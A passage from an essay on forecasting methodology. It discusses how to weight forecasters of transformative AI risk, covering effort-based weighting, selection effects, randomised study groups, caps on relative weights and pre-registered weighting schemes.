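| Project hours plus earlier work | 1,030 | 130 | 12% |

Weighting by effort can raise or lower the forecast relative to equal weighting, depending on which of two reasonable definitions of effort is used, and the two results differ by a factor of more than 20. Weighting by reciprocal scores would probably also lower the forecast, since the XPT participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to be less worried about AI. An organiser who wanted a high or low number could therefore choose a defensible weighting scheme that produced it.

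Engaged forecasters may still be right. Giving the XPT's experts more weight would have improved its forecasts of the four AI advances, and many of those experts worked on existential risk. Discounting engaged forecasters because they are worried would also discard whatever they have learned, so it makes more sense to look for ways to keep their knowledge while limiting selection effects.

Counting only effort made after recruitment would stop forecasters from gaining extra weight through a career in AI safety. That isn't enough by itself, because people still choose how hard to work once they have joined, as the sceptics' 80 hours show. The funder could pay everyone for the same 20 hours and remove only those who don't complete them, which would make weighting by hours unnecessary.

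If 20 hours of study for everyone is too expensive, the funder can choose at random who gets it. Half of the 50 forecasters might study for 20 hours each and the other half for one hour. Because the 20-hour group is chosen at random, its average forecast estimates what the whole panel would think after studying, without giving extra weight to people who were already keen. In the invented panel above, however, the two halves' odds could differ by a factor of about two by chance, even if study had no effect. Asking everyone for a forecast beforehand and measuring how far each person moves would make the comparison much more precise. The experiment would show how study changes opinions but not whether it improves them, since a one-sided reading list would move everybody in the same direction. The reading should therefore include the best critics of each long report.

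Capping how much more weight one forecaster can get than another limits the error that wrong weights can cause. The Good Judgment Project had hundreds of resolved questions to justify giving one person 16 times the weight of another. Nobody has comparable evidence for TAI, so a cap of two or three times seems more defensible. In the five-person example, a cap of three times gives a combined forecast of 11% instead of 21%.

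The funder should also choose several weighting schemes, including equal weights, before seeing any forecasts, and publish the result under each. If the five-person panel's report gives 5.5%, 11% and 21%, readers can see that the result depends heavily on two people. Some decisions will be the same at all three numbers. For the rest, the funder would learn more from reading what those two people wrote, and paying a sceptic to check it, than from adjusting their weights further.
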